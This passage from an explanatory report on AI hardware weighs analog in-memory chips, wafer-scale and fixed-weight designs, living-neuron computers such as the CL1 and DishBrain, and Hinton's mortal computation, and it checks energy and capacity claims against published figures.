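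Stacking memory directly on top of the arithmetic circuits could make a bigger difference, because capacity would no longer depend on the chip's area. The brain's synapses also fill a volume instead of lying on a surface. But a stack traps heat, which limits how much power the circuits underneath can use.

### Groq, Cerebras and fixed-weight chips

Other companies use on-chip memory similarly without calling their chips brain-inspired. Nvidia acquired the chip design of one of them, Groq, in a $20 billion deal in December 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the resulting chip has about 500 megabytes of SRAM, just over twice as much as NorthPole, and that a rack of 256 holds 128 gigabytes. A 31-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights needs about 62 chips. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens a second for a single user on a model of that size,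 about four times the speed of the next-fastest public service. The other services were handling many customers at once, so the comparison favors Groq's design.

The Groq chips have the same capacity problem as NorthPole. One of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs has 576 times as much memory as a Groq chip, and Tom's Hardware expects large mixture-of-experts models to need more than a thousand Groq chips. To address this, Nvidia adds 12 terabytes of ordinary DRAM to each Groq rack and combines the Groq chips with GPUs. Its August 2026 announcement describes the two types of chip working together on every layer of a model.

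Cerebras makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer, which avoids most of the traffic between chips but does not make SRAM denser. Adiletta and colleagues give a figure of four wafers for 70 billion parameters, and at that rate a trillion parameters would take nearly 60. OpenAI has still signed up for Cerebras capacity to serve some of its most advanced models, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia Groq 3 LPU and Groq LPX racks join Rubin platform*.

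The startup Taalas goes further and builds one model's weights permanently into a chip's circuitry. Weights that never change do not need six-transistor cells, so they can take up much less room. In principle, this suits a small, low-power machine better than NorthPole does. But the chip can run only the model it was made for, and making a new chip for a better model is slow and risky. Modha writes that sending a faulty design to the factory "costs a year and the budget". Changing only the parts of the design that hold the weights should be quicker, but the owner would still have to replace the hardware to get an upgrade that a GPU owner could download.

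## Analog chips that compute inside the memory

NorthPole keeps its weights beside the arithmetic circuits, which still have to read them. An analog in-memory chip avoids that step by doing the arithmetic in the memory cells. On IBM's 64-core analog chip, using a weight takes about a fortieth of the energy needed to fetch one from high-bandwidth memory. However, that chip holds only about 4 million weights, and the main results for language models on analog hardware come from simulations.

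### How a crossbar multiplies

A crossbar is a grid of wires with a memory cell wherever a row crosses a column. Each cell is an adjustable resistor whose conductance, or how easily current flows through it, represents a weight. The voltage on each row represents an input. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell equals the voltage times the conductance, so each cell multiplies an input by a weight. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents entering a column wire add together, so the current leaving the column is the sum of these products.

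For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs needs four weights. Suppose the inputs are 0.2 and 0.1 volts. Multiplying volts by microsiemens (µS), a unit of conductance, gives microamps (µA) of current:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 V | 10 µS gives 2 µA | 30 µS gives 6 µA |
| Row 2, at 0.1 V | 20 µS gives 2 µA | 5 µS gives 0.5 µA |
| Total current | 4 µA | 6.5 µA |

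The grid performs four multiplications and two additions in one step, without moving any weights. A grid of 128 by 128 cells performs 16,384 multiplications, also in one step. Since a conductance cannot be negative, designers often use two cells for each weight and subtract one current from the other.

### Converters, noise and drift

The rest of the chip is usually digital, so a digital-to-analog converter turns each input into a voltage, and an analog-to-digital converter turns each column's current back into a number. These converters take up far more room than the memory. *Enabling Energy-Efficient Deployment of Large Language Models on Memristor Crossbar* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a classic 128-by-128 crossbar the two types of converter occupy about 51% and 45% of the area, leaving about 4% for everything else.

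Larger grids would share each converter among more cells, but they are less accurate. The wires have resistance, so cells far from the edge receive a lower voltage than they should. One attention circuit uses grids of at most 64 by 64 cells for this reason.

Analog cells are more prone to errors than digital memory, where a slightly weak 1 still reads as a 1. In the example above, if the 30 µS cell drifts to 27 µS, the second column's current falls from 6.5 to 5.9 µA, an error of 9%. Cells also differ when they leave the factory, and the same cell can give slightly different currents on successive reads.

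The usual remedy is to add similar errors while training the network, so that it learns weights that tolerate them. *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* reports that many networks, including transformers, recovered their full digital accuracy this way. Noise in the inputs and outputs did more damage than noise in the weights, so it is risky to save space by using less precise converters.

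### Four kinds of memory cell

The type of memory determines which errors a chip is prone to and how easily its owner can change the weights. Phase-change memory uses a material that conducts well when its atoms form a crystal and poorly when they are disordered. Short pulses of heat switch it between the two states. Resistive memory, often called a memristor, grows or breaks a thin conducting filament inside an insulator. Flash traps charge on an insulated part of a transistor. A gain cell stores charge on a capacitor, and a separate transistor produces a current that depends on that charge, so reading the cell does not remove the charge.

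| Memory | Keeps its value without power | Rewriting | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-change | Yes | Slow, uses heat | Drift and variation between cells |
| Memristor | Yes | Limited endurance | Imprecise writing |
| Flash | Yes | Slow, high voltage, wears out soonest | Variation and gradual loss of charge |
| Gain cell | Milliseconds to seconds | About 10 nanoseconds, high endurance | Leakage |

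Phase-change memory, memristors and flash suit a model's weights, which stay the same for months. They work poorly for attention, because a transformer adds new keys and values to its cache with every token. Gain cells suit the cache better than the weights. A complete analog transformer would therefore probably need both kinds of memory, plus digital circuits for the steps that neither handles well. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) still lists as an open problem which parts of a language model suit analog hardware.

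Memristors have the best density in theory. Wang and colleagues assume that each one stores 4 bits in an area of 4f², where f is the smallest feature the factory can print. SRAM takes 100f² for a single bit. But memristors are still difficult to write precisely. *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)* (Ielmini and Pedretti, 2025) lists precision, linearity, endurance and the energy used by the converters and control circuits among the unsolved problems.

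### Chips that engineers have built

In 2023, IBM Research described an analog chip with 64 cores, each with a 256-by-256 grid of weights stored in phase-change memory. It was about as accurate as digital hardware in IBM's image recognition tests. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), lists the chip's power use as 6.49 watts. The chip performs 2.48 trillion operations per joule in its high-precision mode and 9.76 trillion in its low-precision mode.

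The paper lists the H100 at 5.65 trillion, between the two. That is Nvidia's peak figure for 8-bit arithmetic on networks in which half the weights are zero and the chip skips them. Without the skipping, the H100's peak is about 2.8 trillion. So on arithmetic alone, the analog chip has no clear advantage in its high-precision mode.

IBM's chip has a much larger advantage when serving a single user, because a GPU's peak figure applies only once the weights have arrived from memory. At 2.48 trillion operations per joule, a multiplication and an addition take about 0.8 picojoules on IBM's chip, while fetching one 8-bit weight from high-bandwidth memory takes 32. At IBM's rate, an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 6 millijoules per token, compared with 260 millijoules for memory reads alone in the worked example at the start.

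But the chip holds only 4.2 million weights, so the same model would need about 1,900 chips. With one user, most of them would be idle at any moment, as on Loihi 2, and the energy lost to static power could easily exceed the 6 millijoules. NorthPole's digital memory is also much denser. One NorthPole chip holds about 90 times as many 4-bit weights as the analog chip in less than six times the area.

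*Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* (Chik, 2026) describes a 40-nanometre memristor chip built by researchers at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It reconstructs the folded surface of a brain in less than half a second. The team says this is 50 to 478 times faster than systems based on Nvidia's A100, an almost tenfold range on one type of problem. The task is also narrow. A network for a single medical task can be small enough to stay on one chip, whereas a capable language model would have to be split among a great many. The claim is about speed, and a faster chip does not necessarily use less energy per task.

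Newer memories that keep their values without power have so far succeeded commercially mainly as storage. According to Katti and colleagues, TSMC, STMicroelectronics, Intel and GlobalFoundries all offer one or more of them, but these products mostly store one bit per cell. Ielmini and Pedretti write that high cost and insufficient performance keep such memories from replacing SRAM, DRAM or flash, and that they fit best inside small control chips. Katti and colleagues judge that chips that compute with analog memory are further from the market than digital neuromorphic chips. They expect neuromorphic hardware in general to sell first for sensors and robots, and think it unlikely to join GPUs in data-centre racks soon.

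### Language models in simulated analog memory

An ordinary language model loses too much accuracy if its weights are copied directly to analog cells. IBM's main answer is to retrain the model. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) retrained Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, using less than 1% as many tokens as the original training. In simulations of analog noise, the retrained models performed about as well as versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit signals.

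That is a respectable result, since 4 bits is already a common choice for digital chips. Büchel and colleagues also found that their retrained models work well on low-precision digital hardware. Analog chips would therefore need to save energy to be worth using, because a digital chip can run the same model at similar accuracy.

Retraining every weight of a large model needs a lot of GPU memory. Li, Ferro and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters*, instead leave the analog weights unchanged and train a small set of additional weights. These can correct for the hardware's errors and adapt the model to a new task without any change to the main memory. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, tested a related method on Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.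 Rescaling the inputs to suit the converters improved the results when the computation was noisy.

Diffusion language models may need less correction than ordinary ones. An ordinary model commits to one token at a time, so a wrong choice caused by noise can affect every later one. A diffusion model starts with a block of blanks and fills it in over several rounds, so it can leave uncertain choices until it has more context. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) finds that diffusion models lose accuracy more gradually as errors in the analog weights grow, and attributes this to putting off uncertain choices.

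Mixture-of-experts models could also suit analog memory because they leave most of their experts unused for each token. Engineers may be able to stack many layers of memory cells on top of one set of converters, but then only a few layers can compute at once. An ordinary model needs all its weights for every token, so it would have to work through the stack a few layers at a time. In 2025, IBM researchers simulated both kinds of model on an idealised stacked chip and found that mixture-of-experts models scaled better.

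Noise remains a problem because it affects some experts much more than others. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) proposes running the sensitive experts on digital hardware and the rest on analog. The weights of each digital expert must again be read from memory, so the energy savings shrink as more experts run digitally. The paper also notes that earlier analog tests used models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, far smaller than most mixture-of-experts models.

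### Attention in gain cells

*Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit design for attention, the part of a transformer that fixed weights cannot handle. The circuit stores the keys in one set of gain-cell grids and the values in another. The query enters the first set as pulses, with longer pulses representing larger numbers. The resulting currents produce new pulses, which pass directly to the second set without a full analog-to-digital conversion in between. A simple counter measures the output pulses.

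The circuit stores each number in only 3 bits and keeps only the latest 1,024 tokens in each layer, so Leroux and colleagues had to adapt OpenAI's GPT-2 to it. When they first switched to a realistic model of the cells, GPT-2's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose to 1,757. Rescaling the signals in each layer brought this down to 21, and additional training lowered it further.

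| GPT-2 version | Public model | Trained from scratch in software | Adapted to the analog circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 43.0% | 41.5% | 41.8% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 55.1% | 50.2% | 51.7% |

The analog version's average accuracy on six tests was 1.2 percentage points below that of the smaller public model and 3.4 below that of the larger one. Leroux and colleagues attribute the 3.4-point gap to shorter training, which is plausible because their own software version scored even lower than the analog one. They also suspect that the circuit's limited signal range will make deeper networks harder to train.

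In simulations of a 28-nanometre circuit, attention used 70,000 times less energy than on an H100 GPU and ran 100 times faster. Nobody has built the circuit, and the GPU baseline was weak. The ratio implies that the H100 used about 5 millijoules per token for one layer's attention, while reading that layer's full key-value cache at 16 bits should take about 0.1 millijoules.

The claim also covers only attention. Each of GPT-2's 144 attention heads, which are separate copies of the mechanism, would use 6.1 nanojoules per token, or less than a microjoule in total. Fetching this small model's weights from high-bandwidth memory would take about 4 millijoules, over 4,000 times as much. Fetching weights would therefore still use almost all of the energy, unless they were stored in another kind of analog memory.

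Leakage could also be a problem in a complete machine. The charge in the simulated silicon cells falls by almost two thirds in 5 milliseconds. This does little harm when the attention circuit runs on its own, because it would process 1,024 tokens in under a millisecond. But a machine that generated 100 tokens a second would take 10 milliseconds per token, and the cells would lose 86% of their charge in that time. Cells made with oxide semiconductors can hold a value for seconds, but 1,024 tokens would take ten seconds at that speed. The chip would probably have to keep refreshing the cells, as DRAM does, and this would use extra energy.

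### A*STAR's two-part crossbar

Wang and colleagues, a team led from Singapore's research agency A*STAR, have another way to avoid rewriting memory. They store the weights in one dense crossbar and compute in a second, which is made of ordinary fixed-value resistors, each with a switch. The chip writes every signal in base 7 with digits from −3 to 3, so 78 becomes 2, −3, 1 (2 × 49 − 3 × 7 + 1). Each digit determines which switches are on, and the weight arrives as the input. Changing a stored number only requires flipping switches, so the same grid can also handle attention.

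The drawback is that the weights have to move from the first crossbar to the second. They stay on the chip, so the distance is short, but this design is closer to near-memory computing than to the crossbar in the worked example.

A*STAR's *Greener crossbars for large language models* (August 2026) reports that the design needs 39 times less area and 18 times less energy than older memristor crossbars. The 2024 paper claims that it uses 69% less energy than GPUs and Google's AI chips, or about a third as much. All these results come from simulation. The accuracy test showed a negligible loss on BERT-Large, a 2018 model with about 340 million parameters.

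### Room for a trillion weights

A very large analog model looks feasible on energy alone. IBM's chip uses 0.8 picojoules per weight. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model that used all its weights would need 0.8 joules per token, so 20 watts would produce about 25 tokens a second. The difficulty is fitting the weights into a small machine. Wang and colleagues calculate that GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would need 274 square millimetres of memristors at 14 nanometres, with two 4-bit cells per weight. The table scales this and other figures to a trillion parameters.

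| Basis | Needed for a trillion weights | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memristor cells alone, 14 nm | 1,570 mm², about two H100 chips | Calculated |
| The same cells filling 4% of a classic crossbar | 39,000 mm², over half of a 300 mm wafer | Calculated |
| ISAAC, an older memristor design | 15,900 chips | Simulated |
| IBM's 64-core phase-change chip | 238,000 chips, 34 m² of silicon | Built |

At full activity, the 238,000 IBM chips would draw 1.5 megawatts. To fit a trillion weights on ten chips the size of an H100, engineers would have to pack the weights about 4,000 times as densely as IBM's chip does. Improving the cells would not be enough, because the converters and wiring around them take up most of the space. *4K-memristor analog-grade passive crossbar circuit* argues that flat on-chip memory could hardly hold even the 137-billion-parameter models of the time. Stacking cells in many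 layers is the obvious solution, if the chip can shed the heat.

Kimi K3 has 4-bit weights, so a very large model can evidently work with only 16 distinguishable levels per weight. Neighbouring levels are about 7% of the full range apart, and a drift of half that makes a weight's level indistinguishable from the next. A chip would have to stay within this margin for years, or its owner would have to recalibrate it regularly. Retraining can make a model more tolerant of drift, but nobody has shown that it works as well at a trillion parameters as at a few billion.

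A manufacturer could avoid rewriting the weights by fixing them permanently, as Taalas does with digital circuits. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) proposes this for models of around a trillion parameters.

### Could older factories make them?

Analog memory does not need the most advanced manufacturing. Peking University's chip uses a 40-nanometre process, and Leroux and colleagues simulated theirs at 28 nanometres, while the H100 belongs to the 5-nanometre generation. Factories can add several types of analog memory in the metal layers above the finished transistors. They also already use some of the materials, such as hafnium oxide, which is common in memristors and serves as an insulator in ordinary transistors.

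Katti and colleagues favour a newer device, the ferroelectric diode, which stores 3 to 5 bits as the electrical polarisation of a thin film. They suggest that SkyWater, an American chip manufacturer, could make versions 90 nanometres across, with 100 megabytes in one array. This projection may be optimistic, because the largest array they describe so far holds 2 kilobytes and Jariwala's own laboratory helped develop the device. A trillion 4-bit weights would fill 5,000 of the proposed arrays.

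Old processes also make the density problem worse. A cell of the same design takes up 41 times as much area at 90 nanometres as at 14. At 90 nanometres, the memristors for a trillion weights would cover about 65,000 square millimetres, nearly a whole 300-millimetre wafer, not counting the converters. The memristors for 8 billion weights would cover about 520 square millimetres, which would fit on one large chip. But if the converters took up the same share of the area as in a classic crossbar, they would raise the total to 13,000 square millimetres.

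Older factories could therefore plausibly make analog chips for small language models well before such chips could be used in a compact trillion-parameter machine. Even the chips for small models would need better converters and reliable cells that each store several bits, which manufacturers do not yet sell in quantity. Katti and colleagues expect analog and similar hybrid designs to improve energy efficiency 10 to 100 times over the next 10 to 20 years. Their baseline is a 28-nanometre digital chip, so the gain over the GPUs available by then would be smaller.

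## Living neurons as computers: DishBrain and the CL1

The chips described so far imitate some feature of the brain. A few companies and laboratories instead compute with living neurons, which store their weights in real synapses. The Australian company Cortical Labs sells a machine that does this, the CL1. Its neurons use less than a thousandth of a watt, but the equipment that keeps them alive draws about 23 watts, slightly more than a whole human brain uses. The neurons have so far learned only very simple tasks.

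### Writing to neurons and reading from them

Brett Kagan, Cortical Labs' chief scientific officer, explains in Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* that technicians turn blood or skin cells into stem cells and grow neurons from those, so none of the cells come from anyone's brain. They spread the neurons over a multielectrode array, a chip covered with tiny metal contacts, where the neurons connect to one another without any plan. The culture lives in a warm, nutrient-rich liquid that a technician or a pump has to keep replacing.

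Software sends information to the culture by pulsing some of the electrodes, which makes nearby neurons more likely to fire. The choice of electrode and the pulse rate can both encode it. The chip reads the culture by detecting the small voltage spikes that neurons produce when they fire, and software counts the spikes in each area.

Nobody can set the synapses directly, so the software must train them through feedback. Cortical Labs bases its method on the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that neural systems act to make their surroundings more predictable. The software sends random pulses after a wrong move and regular pulses after a right one. If the theory is correct, the culture's activity should change so that random pulses become rarer. Cognitive Wonderland's *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* offers a simpler explanation. Synapses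 strengthen when the same patterns of activity repeatedly occur together. Random pulses contain no consistent pattern to strengthen, so the network drifts towards activity that brings regular pulses.

### DishBrain and Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, tested this method on a simplified version of the video game Pong. Their system, DishBrain, used about a million human cells or 800,000 mouse cells. Eight electrodes indicated where the ball was relative to the paddle, and their pulses sped up from 4 to 40 a second as the ball approached. Software moved the paddle up or down by comparing the activity in two sets of "motor" areas. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of random pulses. After a hit, they received a tenth of a second of regular pulses on all eight electrodes.

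The software corrected for differences in activity between the motor areas but had no trained weights, so any learning had to happen in the culture. For comparison, the team ran the game with cell-free dishes, with cultures that received no pulses, and with random noise moving the paddle. Over 399 sessions of 20 minutes, only the cultures that received information and feedback played better in the last 15 minutes than in the first five.

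The improvement was small. The table gives approximate values that Cognitive Wonderland read from the paper's figures.

| Measure | Chance or early play | Cultures after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average hits per rally | 0.7 to 0.9 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Rallies with no hits | 50 to 55% | 48 to 50% |
| Long rallies | 4 to 10% | 10 to 12% |

The task was also very easy, since one line of code that moves the paddle towards the ball might be enough for perfect play. Human cultures started out worse than the controls, so part of their improvement was catching up. The cultures seemed to relearn the game in each session, and Kagan and colleagues found no robust improvement from day to day.

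A second experiment of 486 sessions tested whether the feedback mattered. Cultures improved during a session when they received random and regular pulses, but not when silence replaced the pulses or when the game continued after a miss without any feedback. This is good evidence that feedback changes a culture's behaviour, but weaker evidence for Friston's theory because, as the team acknowledges, the conditions also differed in the stimulation the cells received.

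The paper's language attracted more criticism than its data. Its conclusion attributes "intelligent and sentient behavior" to a single layer of neurons. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), written by 30 researchers, disputed that claim and defended the scientific community's negative reaction. The DishBrain team replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023) that it had used "sentience" in a technical sense, which the original paper defines as being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. Most readers would take the word to mean more than that, since a thermostat that learns its owner's habits would arguably meet the definition. A neuroscientist quoted by the Science Media Centre called the results interesting but unsurprising,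 and described them as simple circuit responses.

### Brainoware

Feng Guo of Indiana University and colleagues introduced Brainoware in 2023. It uses an organoid, a small ball of brain tissue grown from stem cells, and relies on a technique called reservoir computing. The computer turns a sound into a pattern of pulses, and the organoid responds with a more complicated pattern of spikes. A simple statistical formula then converts the firing rates into an answer:

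answer = W × r

Here r is the list of firing rates and W is a table of weights. An ordinary computer adjusts W using labelled examples, while the method treats the organoid as a fixed processor. *Advanced Brain-on-a-Chip for Wetware Computing* reports that the system was 78% accurate at speech recognition, give or take about 5 points.

This is a weaker claim than learning, because the organoid only has to respond to different sounds in consistently different ways. In principle, a tank of water could do the same if a computer read the ripples. However, the organoid may not have stayed entirely fixed. According to *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*, accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% after training, and the connections within the organoid changed. The system still needed the trained formula to turn spikes into answers.

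### The CL1 and FinalSpark

The CL1 puts the culture, its life support and the electronics in one box. Cortical Labs' *Introducing the CL1* says the box can keep neurons alive for up to six months. HotHardware's *Cortical Labs Ships $35K Bio-Computer With Human Brain Cells For AI Research* gives the price as $35,000, or $20,000 each for a rack of 30. It also says the CL1 has 59 inputs, compared with DishBrain's eight. Customers can also run experiments remotely through Cortical Labs' cloud service.

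Reports disagree about the number of neurons. HotHardware gives 800,000, but Scientific American describes that figure as each unit's capacity. The recent experiments used about 200,000.

In August 2026, Cortical Labs, the National University of Singapore's medical school and the data-centre company DayOne unveiled a rack of 20 CL1s in Singapore. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) says the rack has 16 million neurons, while Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) gives 200,000 per unit, or 4 million in total. Nexithon also reports that a site in Melbourne runs 120 units. The partners present the rack as a way to expand AI using less electricity, but Stan notes in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (2026) that their announcement contained no energy figures.

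FinalSpark, a Swiss company, gives researchers remote access to organoids. The company's organoids live about 100 days on average, much longer than in its first experiments, according to Scientific American's *These Living Computers Are Made from Human Neurons*. The university teams using them are still working on basic questions, such as which electrical and chemical signals change an organoid's activity.

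### Learning without trained software

*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cortical Labs and Honda's European research institute, provides the best evidence that neurons on a CL1 can learn. The neurons steered a simulated agent towards food on a 6-by-6 grid. At each step, the culture received one of three signals, indicating whether the smell of food was strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. The agent turned left, moved forward or turned right depending on which area of the culture was most active relative to its usual level.

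The software that translated between the game and the neurons did not change during a trial. Pulses entered at the centre of the chip, and software read the response from three areas equally far from the centre, so the layout did not favour the correct answer.

Zhou and colleagues tried 1,296 combinations of pulse settings on 16 cultures, then tested the best ones on ten more. Five of those ten played five rounds of 30 steps. The study involved about 4,000 hours of play in total. In the top 1% of configurations, the neurons chose the correct action 39% of the time in the first round and 53% in the fifth, compared with 33% by chance. Dishes without cells stayed near 10%. When the team reanalysed the recordings with the three areas swapped, the average improvement disappeared.

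These figures probably overstate the learning, because the team picked the top 1% by their scores in the same experiment, and some runs score well by luck. In the top 10%, accuracy rose only from 35% to 42%. But the team reports that cultures that weren't used to find the settings also learned with them.

The cultures also scored 18 to 25% higher than a small conventional network given the same number of steps. The network needed at least four times as many rounds to match them. This suggests that neurons can learn from few examples, which would be valuable if it held for harder tasks. But the conventional network could train for far longer, and with up to 1,000 rounds it reached about 75% of the maximum score. A computer can also run those rounds much faster than a culture.

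### Who was playing Doom?

In February 2026, Cortical Labs released a video of 200,000 neurons playing Doom, a 1993 shooting game. The company's own description was that they played like a beginner and died often. Sean Cole, the independent researcher who built the system, published its code and notes as *doom-neuron*. It works as follows:

1. A neural network on an ordinary computer, called the encoder, processes the game's screen and the distances to walls. It chooses which electrodes to pulse, how fast and how strongly.
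2. The neurons respond with spikes.
3. A second program, the decoder, multiplies the spike counts by trained weights and selects the character's actions.

A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the encoder and decoder by rewarding successful play. *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) quotes Cole's code, which describes the CL1 as a device that "performs NO computation". The CL1's electronics only deliver pulses and return spike counts, and all the learning software runs elsewhere.

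The encoder could therefore have learned to play Doom by itself, with the neurons only relaying its signals, noisily, to the decoder. Cognitive Wonderland compares this to pressing eight buttons that press the game's seven buttons.

Cole argues that the neurons must contribute because learning stops when zeros or random numbers replace their spikes. This shows that the decoder cannot play on its own, but cutting an ordinary cable would stop the learning too. Buntz (2026), in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, inadvertently showed that a system without living neurons can produce the same pattern. With a simulated signal on an H100, 27% of games passed a modest score threshold, compared with 7% when random numbers replaced the signal and 8% when zeros did.

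Cole's better argument is that rewards kept rising after the encoder stopped learning. But the notes give no figures and no indication of whether the decoder had stopped learning too. Scientific American reports, also without figures, that the combined system outperformed the algorithm on its own, but Cognitive Wonderland could find no published test of this. A convincing test would connect the same encoder directly to the game's controls and compare how quickly the two versions learned. Conventional software certainly did all the interpreting of the screen, and until someone publishes such a test, it is reasonable to assume that it did most of the playing as well.

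### The energy of the cells and of the machine

The brain uses 20 watts and has 86 billion neurons, which works out to about 0.23 billionths of a watt per neuron. If cultured neurons use a similar amount, 200,000 of them need about 47 millionths of a watt.

Zhou and colleagues measured the power draw of 67 CL1s over two days and found a median of 22.7 watts, about half a million times as much as the cells need. Heating, pumps and electronics therefore account for almost all of that power. At the best settings, each move in the grid game took two to four seconds, not counting feedback.

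| What the figure covers | Power | Energy per move | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 neurons | 0.000047 W | 0.0001 to 0.0002 J | Calculated from the brain's power |
| One CL1 | 22.7 W | 45 to 91 J | Calculated from measured power |

Choosing one of three actions thus took as much energy as Verma's single-user H100 needed for 11 to 23 tokens from an 8-billion-parameter language model. Even counting only the energy used by the cells, they do not clearly beat silicon on this task. The conventional network in the comparison had only eight hidden units, so it needed dozens of operations to choose a move. At the H100's single-user rate of 4 billion operations per joule, the energy the cells used for one move would be enough for at least 370,000 operations.

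The 22.7-watt figure also leaves out parts of the system. Zhou and colleagues' cultures matured for 60 days before the tests, and a separate server managed the experiments. In the Doom demonstration, another computer trained the encoder and decoder. Zhou and colleagues compare the CL1 with a GPU workstation that draws around 600 watts, but the workstation can do far more, so the comparison does not show that neurons are efficient.

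Guo tells Scientific American that silicon would need at least a million times as much power as the brain to match it. Even if that is right, the comparison applies to an intact brain, not to a culture with a few hundred thousand neurons.

Life support does not have to use so much power per neuron. A human body keeps 86 billion neurons alive on about 100 watts in total, only five times what the brain uses. If one CL1's heater and pumps could support many more neurons, the power per neuron would fall sharply, but growing and connecting that many is difficult.

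### Obstacles to a larger machine

The human brain has 430,000 times as many neurons as a 200,000-neuron CL1. Matching its neuron count with separate units would take 9.8 megawatts and cost $8.6 billion at the rack price. With 800,000 neurons in each unit, the total would still be 2.4 megawatts and about $2.2 billion. The result would not be a brain, because neurons in different units could communicate only through electrodes.

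Neuron cultures have learned to link a few input signals to two or three actions, and with a trained readout they have helped to classify sounds. Nothing they have done so far resembles the abilities of a language model. Larger cultures might do much more, as brains do, but there are several obstacles to building them.

Thick tissue needs a blood supply because without one, oxygen from the surrounding liquid reaches only the outer few tenths of a millimetre, and cells deeper inside die. *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications* reviews efforts to grow organoids with blood vessels. A flat culture avoids this problem, but Kagan and colleagues note that a single layer allows far fewer connections than even a small animal's three-dimensional brain.

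The electrodes are another bottleneck. A CL1 has one input for about every 3,400 neurons, and flat electrodes under an organoid reach only the neurons near its surface. In the grid game, the culture received less than one bit of information per second about where the food was. This was partly to keep the task simple, but how to encode richer information is still an unsolved problem. Zhou and colleagues say it is unknown whether their method would work with complex inputs.

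Cultures also vary. In DishBrain, a culture whose activity was too uneven across the chip played no better than the controls. In the grid game, the worst 1% of configurations became less accurate over the five rounds. A chip factory can make millions of nearly identical processors, whereas organoid computing still has no standard manufacturing process.

Finally, cultures die within months, and nobody can copy what they have learned. The electrodes cannot read the strength of every synapse, and there is no way to set a new culture's synapses to match. Each replacement has to mature and then learn the task from the beginning.

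## Hinton's mortal computation and the problem of training at low power

In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise the standard method of training neural networks, proposed what he called mortal computation, in which artificial hardware would lose what it had learned when it stopped working, as a culture of neurons does when it dies. Accepting this loss could allow the hardware to run on very low power. So far, low-power hardware can run models trained on GPUs and add small skills to them, but nobody has used it to train a capable model from scratch.

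### The proposal

Hinton proposed mortal computation in a paper on a new training method, the forward-forward algorithm. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) sets out the whole argument. Digital computers need a lot of energy and precise manufacturing so that the same model runs identically on different machines. A computer that learns could do without that guarantee. A cheap analog chip could learn as a brain does, by finding weights that work for its own circuits, however they behave.

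Those weights would be of little use on any other chip. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) quotes Hinton as writing that such a computation "dies with the hardware". A digital model's weights are immortal by comparison, since they are a file that any suitable machine can run.

Kleiner finds two possible meanings in the proposal. A mortal computation could be an ordinary one whose details no outsider knows, or it could depend on physical properties that no ordinary program captures. In the first case, someone could in principle copy the computation by measuring the chip's unknown details.

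By 2023 Hinton thought large-scale digital computation was probably far better than mortal computation at acquiring knowledge. *Mortal Computation* (2023), by contrast, argues that artificial general intelligence may require mortal computation.

### Why backpropagation suits analog chips badly

Developers train nearly all large models with backpropagation, which starts from the error in the output and works backwards to find how each weight contributed. Suppose a tiny network multiplies an input of 2 by a first weight of 3, giving 6, and then by a second weight of 0.5, giving 3. If the right answer is 4, the error is −1, and the two weights' contributions are:

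second weight: error × 6 = −6

first weight: error × 0.5 × 2 = −1

Both are negative, so both weights should increase. The first line uses the intermediate result, 6, which the chip must store until it has computed the error. The second line uses the second weight. A digital computer stores this weight exactly, but an analog cell set to 0.5 might behave like 0.4, and the first weight's correction would then be a quarter too large. In a deep network, such mistakes compound from layer to layer.

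An analog chip could do the backward calculation itself by running its crossbars in reverse. Dupuis, Renaudineau and colleagues (2026), in *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses*, explain that this takes extra converters or a second copy of the weights. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) describes one small demonstration, in which a light-based chip with a 16-by-16 grid used backpropagation to learn a noisy version of XOR, a classic toy problem, with 94% accuracy on its training data.

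Changing the weights is difficult too. Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, describe the usual procedure for memristors, which is to write a value, read it back and repeat until it is right. This uses a lot of energy and wears out the cells, which is a problem because training requires a great many small changes.

Most engineers avoid these problems by training a model on an ordinary computer and copying the weights to the chip. The alternatives below are attempts to train the model on the chip itself.

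### The forward-forward algorithm

Hinton's algorithm replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass:

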